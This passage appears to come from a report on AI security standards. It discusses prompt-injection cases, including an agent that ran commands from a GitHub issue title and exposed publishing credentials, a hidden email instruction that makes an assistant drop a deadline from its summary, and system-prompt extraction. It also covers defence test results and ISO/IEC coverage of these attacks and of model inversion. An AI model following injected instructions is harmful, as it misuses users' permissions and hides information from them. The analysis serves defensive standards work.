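A provision on data poisoning may not cover this attack, because standards writers usually use that term for tampering with training data, which this attack leaves untouched. Defences against prompt injection may miss it too, since a false bank account number isn't an instruction.

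### Disclosure of the system prompt

An attacker trying to extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) controls only their own messages. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case in which a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions.

The harm from a stolen prompt depends on what the developer wrote in it. A prompt that asks for a polite tone does little harm if stolen, but one that describes fraud checks could help a fraudster evade them, and one that contains a password exposes whatever the password protects.

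*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well applications keep such secrets. It used an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, the first two within ten rounds. A filter in the application's own code was the only defence that held. It checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

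A filter suits this test well because the developer knows the secret and the code can search for it. It would probably do worse at protecting the general content of a long prompt, which a model can paraphrase in many ways. Keeping passwords out of prompts seems safer than relying on a filter.

### Misuse of an agent's tools

When a model can call tools, an injected instruction can have effects outside the conversation. An attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads can make it send a message, run a program or change a file with the permissions of the person or company it works for. This can harm anyone those tools can reach, including people who have never used the agent.

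In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call.

In December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that people posted on its public GitHub page, according to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it. An attacker could therefore write instructions in a report's title that led the agent to run commands, which opened a path to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

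Researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on February 9. It then shut the agent down within 30 minutes, but when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one. On February 17 someone used the still-active credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program, OpenClaw, without users' consent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the same sequence but describes the attacker as having "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

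Rizwan lists Cline's fixes, which include removing the agent, ruling out command access for any replacement and ending the use of long-lived publishing credentials. None of them makes the model better at spotting malicious text. Better credential handling would have prevented the February release even with the injection flaw in place.

### One email, step by step

In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and another that looks like marketing. Suppose the marketing email contains invisible instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

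The text passes through several components on its way, and most of them have some chance to intervene.

| Component | What it could do | Would that stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Reject the email or strip out invisible text | Only if it recognises the email as hostile or the text as hidden |
| Code that builds the prompt | Label the email as outside text that the model should not obey | Sometimes, since the model may still obey it |
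| Model | Ignore the instruction | Often, but not reliably |
| Tool permissions | Allow the assistant to read emails but not change them | Yes for marking the message as read, no for leaving it out of the summary |
| Approval step | Ask the user before changing any message | Yes for marking it as read, if the user looks at the request properly |
| Display | Show a list of unread messages, taken directly from the mailbox, beside the summary | Yes for the omission, if the message is still unread and the user checks the list |

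The permission check is the most dependable item in the table because its result doesn't depend on how the attacker phrased the instruction. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't mark messages in the user's inbox as read, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

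The rule makes assistants less useful, since people want them to tidy an inbox as well as read it. It also doesn't prevent a misleading summary, because writing one takes no special permission. The user would need another way to see what the summary left out. In this case the user can check the mailbox, but there may be no such independent record when an assistant summarises a 200-page report.

### How well the defences work

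In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents that complete computing tasks by typing commands. They wrote 40 tasks and 56 attacks, and placed each attack in something the agent would come across while working, such as a file or a program's output. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of its runs and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of them, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have missed the attack.

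To compare defences, the team used five models, 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. The attack success rates are therefore much higher than in the full test.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructions that warn the model about injection | 14.3% |
| Labels that mark where outside text came from | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
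| Qwen Guard, a separate safety model | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety model | 44.0% |

A few sentences of warning were a better defence than a second model, and they cost little. As a side effect, the warning raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42.4 percentage points but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is slightly uneven because, for four of the five models, the team ran the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks.

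A larger limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues chose the attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can adjust to a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When the attack could adapt, only Progent, which restricts which tools an agent may use and how, remained effective. That is consistent with the email example, but tests on one small model with one method of adapting attacks are not enough to show that the result would hold everywhere.

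### What changes for a standard written for classifiers

It is harder to write a testable provision on prompt injection than on evasion of an image classifier. For evasion, a committee could fairly easily write a provision such as "When each pixel changes by no more than 1%, the classifier shall still label at least 90% of the test images correctly." Every test image has a known label, and the 1% limit defines which attacks count. But a system that summarizes an inbox has no single correct output to test against, because a good summary can take countless forms. There is also no obvious way to measure how far one sentence is from another, or to set a limit on the attack.

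Someone or something therefore has to judge each result, and the judge can be badly wrong. *INFUSE* relied mainly on a single AI judge. Its agreement with human judges was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss compromised runs. A panel of three AI judges reached 0.92.

Scoring software can also misreport how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same runs in two ways. A scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the targeted tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while one that also checked what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2%. One model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8% but an actual rate of zero. It encountered the injected text in 41 of 43 attacks and ignored it every time. Another fault made the measured rate too low. It lost 91% of the attacks before they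 reached the agent but still counted them as trials, which would make almost any product look safe. If a standard set a limit of 5%, the choice of scorer could decide whether a product passed.

Good test results are weak evidence that a system will resist attack wordings nobody has tried. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an early example. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). Specialists then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

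The usual statistics don't help much in interpreting a result of no leaks in 15,000 attempts, because an attacker can keep looking for the wording that works. They would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by 15,000), but only if attacks were random draws from a fixed pool. A standard could require testers to adapt their attacks and give them a minimum budget, but two laboratories might then get different results for the same product because one had better attackers. Sharing known attacks would help somewhat. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too.

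It also matters whether a laboratory tests the model alone or the whole product. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own set-up and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Of the 456 attacks, 102 (22%) worked again. Some decline was likely anyway, because they repeated only attacks that had already worked, but a drop this large suggests that the software around a model strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. A certificate for the model alone would not cover that software, and one for the whole product could become outdated when the developer connects a new tool.

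Permissions are much easier to write into a standard. A standard could say, for example, "While processing an email from outside the organisation, the assistant shall be unable to send, alter or delete any message." A tester can attempt each of those actions and check whether the system blocks it. The test doesn't require cleverly worded attacks or anyone to judge the output, and its results should be repeatable. The provision would not prevent a misleading summary, but it would limit the damage even from injections that nobody has thought of yet.

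In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents as the third most important priority for AI security. The report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that some organisations already apply "least privilege" to their agents, giving each one only the access its task requires.

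### Attacks on a system and harms from its output

Generative AI can cause harm without being attacked. A person who makes a deepfake of a politician with a video generator may be using the product as its maker designed it to be used. The system works normally, and the victims are the politician and the people the video deceives. In the email example, the attacker targets the system itself, and the victim is its user.

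*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as protecting systems from unauthorised use, loss of availability and loss of integrity, and keeping AI accountable. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The framework lists technical threats separately from its 25 categories of harmful content, but includes both because attackers often combine them.

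Jailbreaks are the main overlap between attacks on generative AI and harm from its output. Someone who makes a deepfake by bypassing a video generator's refusals has attacked the system and also harmed someone with its output. The two problems have different remedies, though. Stronger refusals may stop the jailbreak, but they don't prevent deepfakes from a generator that has no refusals. Labels on synthetic video may help viewers without making any system more secure.

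Standards often put both kinds of problem under one heading, and tests can do the same. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) ran 50 hostile prompts three times each against a small chatbot that read customers' emails. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its role, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. After they removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around them, the success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the remaining successes were leaks and how many were merely off-topic replies. The success rate for direct jailbreaks also fell, from 70% to 10%, but it isn't clear why, since neither change deals with what a user types.

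A developer could meet a provision such as "The provider shall prevent harmful outputs" with a filter for violent or sexual content. That filter would not catch the summary in the email example, which omits a message but is polite and well written. The two safety models in Nguyen and colleagues' test had a similar weakness. They were designed to classify unsafe conversation, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker's text was in files and program output.

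## General security and AI management standards: ISO/IEC 27001, 42001 and 24029

A company that runs an AI system may already be certified for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, and it can now be certified for AI management under ISO/IEC 42001. Both certificates concern how the company handles risk, so neither shows that a particular model resists inversion or prompt injection.

### How a management system standard works

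A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes that an organisation uses to pursue an aim. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security management systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* notes that the two standards have a similar structure. Under both, the organisation decides which activities the system will cover, identifies the risks and chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. It then audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects any problems. An outside body can audit the system and certify it.

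An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists controls, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to apply them. ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) has its own list in Annex A and guidance on using it in Annex B. It leaves most decisions to the organisation, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may design its own controls. The organisation can also leave out any Annex A control if it gives a reason in its statement of applicability.

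This flexibility is needed because the same text has to work for a hospital, a bank and a three-person software firm. But two companies with the same certificate may have made very different decisions about the same attack.

### One risk, followed through the clauses

Suppose a company sells a face recognition service for office doors. It trained the model on photographs of its clients' employees, and for each query the service returns a confidence score for every name. An attacker with a client's account could use those scores to reconstruct employees' faces through model inversion.

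Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company would probably list the photographs as an asset, restrict who can open them and log each access. But the attacker sends ordinary queries from a valid account and receives the scores the service is supposed to return, without ever opening the photographs. The company wouldn't learn about this threat from ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guide to assessing security risks, either, because the guide doesn't mention threats specific to AI, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*.

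ISO/IEC 42001 gives the company more chances to notice the problem, but at each stage the company could miss the risk or decide to accept it.

| Stage in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company must do | How the model could stay vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) | Decide which activities the management system covers | The certificate covers a different product |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Identify risks that affect its AI objectives, and judge their consequences and, where applicable, likelihood | Nobody on the team has heard of inversion |
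| Evaluation (6.1.2) | Compare each risk with the company's own criteria | The team rates an attack by a client as too unlikely to matter |
| Treatment (6.1.3) | Choose controls and compare them with Annex A | The team chooses a query limit that is too loose to stop the attack |
| Approval (6.1.3) | Have a designated manager accept the remaining risk | The manager accepts it |

None of these clauses mentions inversion, and neither do the titles of the nine controls for an AI system's life cycle listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk AIV and ISO42001* (2024). The nine include "AI system verification and validation", "AI system operation and monitoring" and "AI system recording of event logs". The company could meet these three by measuring how often the doors open for the right person, watching for outages and storing the logs.

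Annex B is more detailed, but the company only has to consider its guidance, so an attack that appeared only there could rank no higher than "recommended" on the scale of coverage levels. OWASP AI Exchange's *使用による脅威*, a Japanese edition of its guide to attacks through a model's inputs, judges that Annex B covers monitoring fully but only in general terms. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* finds only a brief mention of risks to data during development.

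A note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. For security threats, ISO/IEC 23894 refers to ISO/IEC 24028, a report on trustworthy AI. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have to follow two references to find the list of attacks in ISO/IEC 24028, which OWASP AI Exchange considers less comprehensive than its own.

The best argument that a certified company ought to find the risk is that another clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess how a system's "foreseeable misuse" could affect people. Researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition model in 2015, so an auditor could reasonably call this misuse foreseeable and object if the assessment left it out. That depends on the auditor knowing about the attack, and even then the company could add inversion to its list of risks and accept it.

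Much the same could happen with prompt injection. If the company's email assistant works through each employee's account, a stranger's email could make it forward a confidential file, and the access check would allow this because the request comes from an authorised account. The risk assessment may contain only a general entry such as "the assistant makes mistakes" and list a reminder to staff to check its work as the control.

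An organization certified to both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 may still overlook model inversion. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, observes that the ISO standards don't clearly define where the security management system ends and the AI management system begins. The security and AI teams could each assume that the other is responsible for inversion.

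### What the robustness standards measure

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is much closer to a test of the model itself. Mavroyiannos and colleagues chose its first two parts for detailed study in the GuardAI project. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a network behaves as intended.

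The simplest property in Part 2 is stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes within set bounds. For a classifier f, an image x and a set D of altered versions of x, the requirement is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D

In one of the standard's examples, D contains every rotation of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees, and the network has to label them all "car". Ordinary testing can only sample such a set. Even a 10-by-10-pixel grey image has 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) versions if each pixel can stay the same or become one step darker or lighter.

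A formal method analyses the whole set of permitted inputs at once. Suppose a toy network has one input, brightness b, and gives "car" a score of 3b and "aeroplane" a score of b + 0.5. Abstract interpretation, one such method, calculates the range of each score over that set.

| Permitted brightness | "Car" score | "Aeroplane" score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Proof: "car" always scores higher |
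| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.1 | Inconclusive: the ranges overlap |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Counterexample: at 0.2, "aeroplane" wins |

In the middle row, "car" in fact always wins, since 3b is greater than b + 0.5 whenever b is above 0.25. The method cannot show this because it treats the two ranges separately. More precise methods would prove it but need more computing, which becomes a serious problem for large networks. Part 2 describes self-attention, a central component of the transformer networks behind most language models, as the hardest part of those networks to verify.

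The standard defines three other properties. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. Relevance is whether the network relies on sensible parts of the input, such as the wheels when it identifies a vehicle. Reachability is whether a system that acts repeatedly could ever enter a bad state, such as an aircraft collision.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires anyone who uses a stability criterion to state the inputs and outputs it covers. It doesn't set how large a change the network has to withstand, so a developer can follow the method whether they prove stability for rotations of 1 degree or 20.

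The ISO/IEC (2025) draft of Part 3 covers statistical tests and has the same limitation. It requires the organisation to choose a threshold before the assessment starts, and a system that meets the threshold counts as robust. So if a model's accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 88% on noisy ones, it passes with a permitted drop of 10 points and fails with 5. The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long. It suggests measuring how often a network misclassifies inputs when an attacker may change them by up to a fixed amount, and names some ways to generate the changes.

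These methods suit evasion attacks, which try to make a model produce a wrong output. Attacks that extract information about training data, such as membership inference, can succeed even when the model diagnoses a patient correctly, so a perfectly stable model could still leak. Improving robustness scores might even reduce privacy, since Torp and colleagues measured a trade-off between the two.

Prompt injection looks closer to evasion, since the attacker controls part of the input. Part 3's examples include adding random web addresses to social media posts and checking that the output doesn't change. But a summary of an inbox should change when a new email arrives. A test for prompt injection would have to separate changes that reflect the email's content from changes caused by the model following the email's instructions, and a stability property doesn't distinguish the two.

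### ENISA's study of the gaps

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the first major study of gaps in these standards in March 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and ISO/IEC 42001 was unfinished. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) begins with two meanings of the cybersecurity of AI. In the narrow sense, it means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes. The broad sense adds features that make a system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness and transparency.

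The study mainly uses the narrow sense, but the authors argue that it can't be separated from the broader one. Human oversight, for instance, helps staff notice the odd behaviour that an attack causes. The authors also see a risk that security committees and AI committees will write conflicting standards for the same feature.

Their examples of attacks include model inversion, membership inference, model extraction, evasion, poisoning and "sponge" inputs, a form of resource exhaustion. Prompt injection isn't among them, which suggests that such lists date quickly.

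The study mainly argues that AI is essentially software, so standards for software security and quality can apply to it if someone explains how. Its main example is data poisoning. Quality standards already cover data manipulation, which includes poisoning, but a reader who looks up "poisoning" won't find the term. A short guide could explain the connection.

Bezombes and colleagues also set out where this argument runs out. An organisation complies with ISO/IEC 27001 as a whole, whereas the right defences depend on the particular system. Some AI models are too opaque for the usual software quality checks. The authors identified three main gaps:

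- **Traceability of data and components.** A dataset may come from many sources and go through several transformations, and a model may include parts that other people built. Without a record of this history, it is hard to find out where poisoned data came from.
- **Metrics and testing for machine learning.** A model makes some mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, and small changes in its input can cause large changes in its output. The authors suggested that users who know a model's normal error rates could treat a departure from them as a possible sign of attack. That might reveal large-scale poisoning, but inversion needn't change the error rates at all.
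- **The pace of change.** Defences against evasion and poisoning were still research topics, and results were often not comparable. Models that keep learning after release were a particular difficulty, because their developers would have to check new training data continuously.

They also found a lack of standards for the skills of the people who would audit and test AI systems. They warned that without such standards, incompetent assessors could make bad decisions and even distort the market.

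The study is limited because the text of many standards, especially drafts, was almost impossible to obtain, so the researchers could judge those documents only by their titles. Its finding on traceability is also unclear. The conclusions describe traceability as largely unaddressed in practice but well covered in various standards and drafts, which would mean the problem is mostly that organizations have not adopted them.

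### Which gaps later standards have addressed

Standards bodies have since done much of what ENISA recommended. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats specific to AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) intends these requirements to make audits more consistent, but they cover auditing an organisation's management, which an auditor can do well without knowing how to attack a model.

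The ISO/IEC 5259 series, most of it published in 2024, covers data quality. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, its third part sets requirements for managing data quality but doesn't define detailed methods or metrics. They also describe how GuardAI applied the first part to images from surveillance drones by removing blurred frames, checking the labels in each batch by hand, and obscuring faces and number plates. These steps improve the data and protect the people in it, but they might not catch deliberate poisoning, since an attacker can submit a sharp, correctly labelled image that contains a hidden pattern.

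The second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is relevant to metrics and testing, came out five months after ENISA's study. The draft technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of AI systems, including ways to measure calibration, which is whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Well-calibrated scores are useful to a doctor, but calibration doesn't measure whether the model has memorised patients' records.

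For models that keep learning, the draft of 24029-3 requires developers to assess an updated model on both the new data and the old, and to keep the results. This would show whether an update had made the model less robust, though possibly only after the model had learned from poisoned data.

The largest remaining gap is between checking an organisation and checking a system. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a defence achieves its security goal.

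### Is AI just software?

The argument that general standards suffice is partly right, because many attacks on AI systems exploit their servers, ordinary code and user accounts. OWASP AI Exchange advises companies to extend their existing security programme and says they do not need a separate secure development framework for AI.

| Ordinary measure | What it does for an AI system | What it leaves open |
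|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps outsiders away from the model file and the training data | Attacks by someone with a valid account |
| Patching | Removes known flaws in the software around the model | The model's tendency to follow instructions in outside text |
| Logging | Records who sent which queries | Recognising which queries form an attack |
| Integrity checks on files | Reveal changes to a dataset after the company has stored it | Data that an attacker poisoned before the company collected it |

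Access control also helps indirectly against attacks that it can't block. OWASP AI Exchange points out that many attacks through a model's inputs become much easier once the attacker has its parameters, so protecting the model file limits an attacker to what the service returns. The Cline incident also supports the argument, since the missing safeguard was correct handling of credentials, a long-established security practice.

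Conventional software teams normally avoid using real customer data during development, but teams that train AI models often need it. Their development environments then need the kind of protection that companies usually reserve for live systems.

The argument is weakest for attacks through permitted queries. Most security controls stop users from doing what they aren't allowed to do, but in the door example the attacker does only what a client may do. Suppose the client's doors send 5,000 queries a day and the attacker adds 100. Traffic rises by 2%, which few monitoring systems would flag, and within 100 days the attacker has made 10,000 queries. A company could watch for series of unusual images or stop returning exact scores. Both controls are sensible, but someone has to know about inversion to think of them.

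Companies and researchers who have tried to apply general standards to AI have had to add to them. Microsoft's *AI risk assessment* adapts the controls in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to each stage of building an AI system, from collecting data to responding to threats. Its section on business continuity, for example, covers the loss of intellectual property through model theft.

Pötsch similarly compared IT-Grundschutz, a detailed German security catalogue compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with a framework of AI security practices from ENISA. Existing modules on subjects such as backups, cloud services and general software could be reused, but Pötsch concluded that the catalogue needed four new ones, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. The paper outlines what each new module should contain but doesn't test whether following the modules would stop an attack.

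## ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems, and 27091 on privacy

A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 can still overlook model inversion because neither standard mentions it. This oversight became harder to excuse on October 14, 2026, when ISO/IEC 27090 was published. The new standard covers about a dozen attacks on AI systems, including model inversion and prompt injection, and suggests how to detect and counter them. But it contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. A companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, had reached its final draft by July 2026 and covers some of the same attacks.

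### Four years of drafting

An SC 27 working group on security controls and services started the project in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the company IsecT's website about the ISO/IEC 27000 series of security standards. The page describes the contents in more detail than ISO's public summary, but it is one commentator's account and quotes little of the text. Checking it requires buying the standard, and even the final draft, ISO/IEC (2026), cost at least €233.60 in Germany.

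National standards bodies finished voting on a committee draft, ISO/IEC (2024), in March 2024 and on the next draft, ISO/IEC (2025), in July 2025. The final draft, ISO/IEC (2026), followed in March 2026. ISO doesn't normally accept technical changes to a final draft, so the content was probably settled about seven months before publication.

The 2024 draft covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, whereas the published text, ISO/IEC (2026), covers "security threats and compromises" specific to them. This narrows the scope, because a failure can be an accident but a compromise normally implies an attacker. The committee also dropped "guidance" from the title, and the scope now gives the aim as providing information, although ISO's summary still calls the document guidance.

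### What the standard contains

Clause 5 covers the application of information security to AI, clause 6 the types of compromise, and clause 7 the mitigations. IsecT counts at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. Another is output injection, in which a model's reply carries an attack on whatever receives it, such as a script that runs in the user's browser. The standard spends about a page on each threat, its consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) reports that the standard has more than 100 references.

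Clause 7 also covers how mitigations interact with threats and with each other. This is useful in a standard because defences can conflict or create new risks, which a company that chose its defences one threat at a time could easily miss. Torp and colleagues found that defences against inversion weakened face classifiers' resistance to evasion. A hospital that stores every query to its diagnostic model to spot attacks also builds up a collection of patient data that someone could steal. IsecT doesn't report which conflicts the clause discusses.

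Annex A maps attacks to the stages of a system's life cycle and to the assets they affect. The map is particularly helpful for model inversion, which happens when the model is in use but puts the training data at risk. Van der Veer classified it this way in a 2024 overview of AI threats. The operations team might notice the attack, but a different team has to put many of the defences in place before training ends.

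Annex B covers AI versions of conventional attacks. IsecT gives no examples, but resource exhaustion would fit. Attackers have long overloaded websites with huge numbers of requests, and they may be able to overload a model with a few requests that each require a lot of computation.

Annex C is about federated machine learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Three hospitals might each train the model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in its parameters to a central server. The records stay where they are, but the arrangement introduces potential attackers that ordinary training doesn't have. Any of the hospitals could poison the shared model, and the changes it sends may reveal something about its patients.

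### What guidance status means

A software supplier could tell a hospital that it follows ISO/IEC 27090 even if it had read the page on model inversion and decided not to round its confidence scores because rounding would make the product less useful to doctors. An auditor could not point to any provision that the supplier had broken.

The standard doesn't help a company show that it complies with EU law either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that following ISO/IEC 27090 creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. In its example, the maker of a network-connected coding agent sold as standalone software has to satisfy both laws and might use ISO/IEC 27090 only to cover subjects that the European standards leave out. The maker would need to know what those subjects are, but in April 2026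 nobody had published a mapping between ISO/IEC 27090 and the two European standards on AI security.

Guidance can still affect what companies do. The face recognition company in the earlier example could once have argued that model inversion was too obscure to count as the "foreseeable misuse" that ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess. That argument is weaker now that an international standard describes the attack. Even an auditor who doesn't know the machine learning research can ask why the company's risk assessment leaves it out.

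A customer can also write the guidance into a contract. A clause such as "The supplier shall follow ISO/IEC 27090" would be hard to enforce, for the same reason that the hospital's question is easy to answer. A contract that named a specific measure and a required result would be stronger, but the customer would have to define the result. Other committees can also reuse the text, as CEN-CENELEC did when it adapted a definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

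SC 27 has started another project that is closer to product certification. The planned standard, numbered 26160, would provide notes on applying the ISO/IEC 15408 series, known as the Common Criteria, to AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against security claims that come from its maker or from a profile for that type of product. The notes would help evaluators interpret the existing checks for products that contain AI, but they wouldn't necessarily set a limit on leakage, because the maker or the profile determines the claims. The project was at an early stage in February 2026.

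### How far it covers model inversion and prompt injection

ISO/IEC 27090 covers both attacks at the "recommended" level of the coverage scale, since it names and describes each one and offers ways to counter it. The standard contains no requirements, so its coverage can't reach the two higher levels.

The ranking depends partly on whether the standard recommends defences, using "should", or only describes what they do, in which case "described" would be the right level. IsecT calls the text on each threat "advice" but doesn't quote the provisions on these two attacks, and the official scope refers to "descriptions of how to detect and mitigate" threats. The difference matters little to developers, because they don't have to follow a recommendation either.

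For model inversion, the main benefit of the standard is that a company learns that the attack exists. The face recognition company, for example, could then consider returning fewer details. The standard probably mentions such controls, since the OWASP AI Exchange contributed to it. Van der Veer's 2024 list of the Exchange's controls includes obscuring confidence scores, limiting the rate of queries and filtering sensitive records out of training data. Some detail must have been lost, though, because the Exchange contributed 70 pages and the April 2025 draft, ISO/IEC (2025), was only 46 pages long.

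Smith and colleagues showed that whether a defence works depends heavily on the attack used to test it, so the company can't judge its own defence from a page of advice.

IsecT lists membership inference and model inversion together as methods to distinguish the data points used in training, which describes only membership inference. The simplification may be IsecT's own, but if the standard also treats the two as one threat, a reader could run a membership inference test and wrongly assume it covers both.

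The prompt injection text has to cover a lot in little space. Direct and indirect injection have different attackers and victims, and the best defences often lie in the software around the model. A reader could learn that the defences include warnings to the model, a separate safety model and restricted permissions, but not that some are far more useful than others. Test results like Nguyen and colleagues' would show some of the differences, but they go out of date too quickly to belong in a standard that takes years to revise. The principle that an agent should have no more access than its task requires should last longer.

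It is unclear when the committee added prompt injection to the text. An earlier version of IsecT's page *ISO/IEC 27090*, which described a 2025 draft, didn't mention it among the threats. Both versions of the page give only examples of threats, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee added it late.

### The argument over scope

IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* mainly criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. IsecT argues that the standard gives too little attention to accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power problems, to people inside the organisation, and to harm to anyone other than the system's owner. It also regrets that the standard leaves out criminals' use of AI and the use of AI for defence.

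Gekker and colleagues offer some independent support on accidents, arguing that AI security standards should address unintentional harm from failures and errors as well as attacks. Their recommendation is general and does not assess ISO/IEC 27090.

The usual defence of a narrow scope is that other documents cover the rest. The OWASP AI Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets, such as model parameters, and leaves the protection of assets such as an ordinary user database to the many existing resources on the subject. A standard that repeated all this material would be much longer, would probably take longer to draft, and could contradict the standards it copied from. IsecT accepts that standardising anything in such a fast-changing field is extremely difficult, and expects ISO to improve the text in later editions.

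This defence works well for power cuts and for most software bugs, which affect AI systems much as they affect other systems. It also works for criminals' use of AI. Someone who writes phishing emails with a chatbot isn't attacking the chatbot, and securing the chatbot against model inversion won't protect the people who receive the emails.

It is less convincing for accidents that only an AI system could have. For example, a chatbot might answer a customer's innocent question with another customer's address, which it memorised during training. A company that looks only for attacks might leave this out of its risk assessment because no attacker is involved, and a general security standard is unlikely to mention memorisation. The defences, including deduplication and output filters, are much the same as those against training data extraction, so a short note about accidental leaks would add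 little to the standard's length.

IsecT's complaint about insiders seems overstated. An employee who poisons a dataset uses much the same methods as an outsider who has broken in, and advice on checking the data helps against both. Ordinary security standards also cover staff access. IsecT has since softened its wording, from "disregarding" insiders and accidents on its page about the 2025 draft to "largely disregarding" them on its page about the published standard.

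The complaint about harm to third parties is the most serious of the three. ISO/IEC 27090 does include attacks that harm people other than the system's owner. Model inversion harms the people in the training data, and indirect prompt injection typically harms the user. But IsecT describes the threats the standard covers as those that concern the owner. An owner who weighs only its own losses may reasonably ignore an attack that does it little harm, however much the attack harms other people. ISO/IEC 27091 is the more natural place to consider those people.

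### ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy

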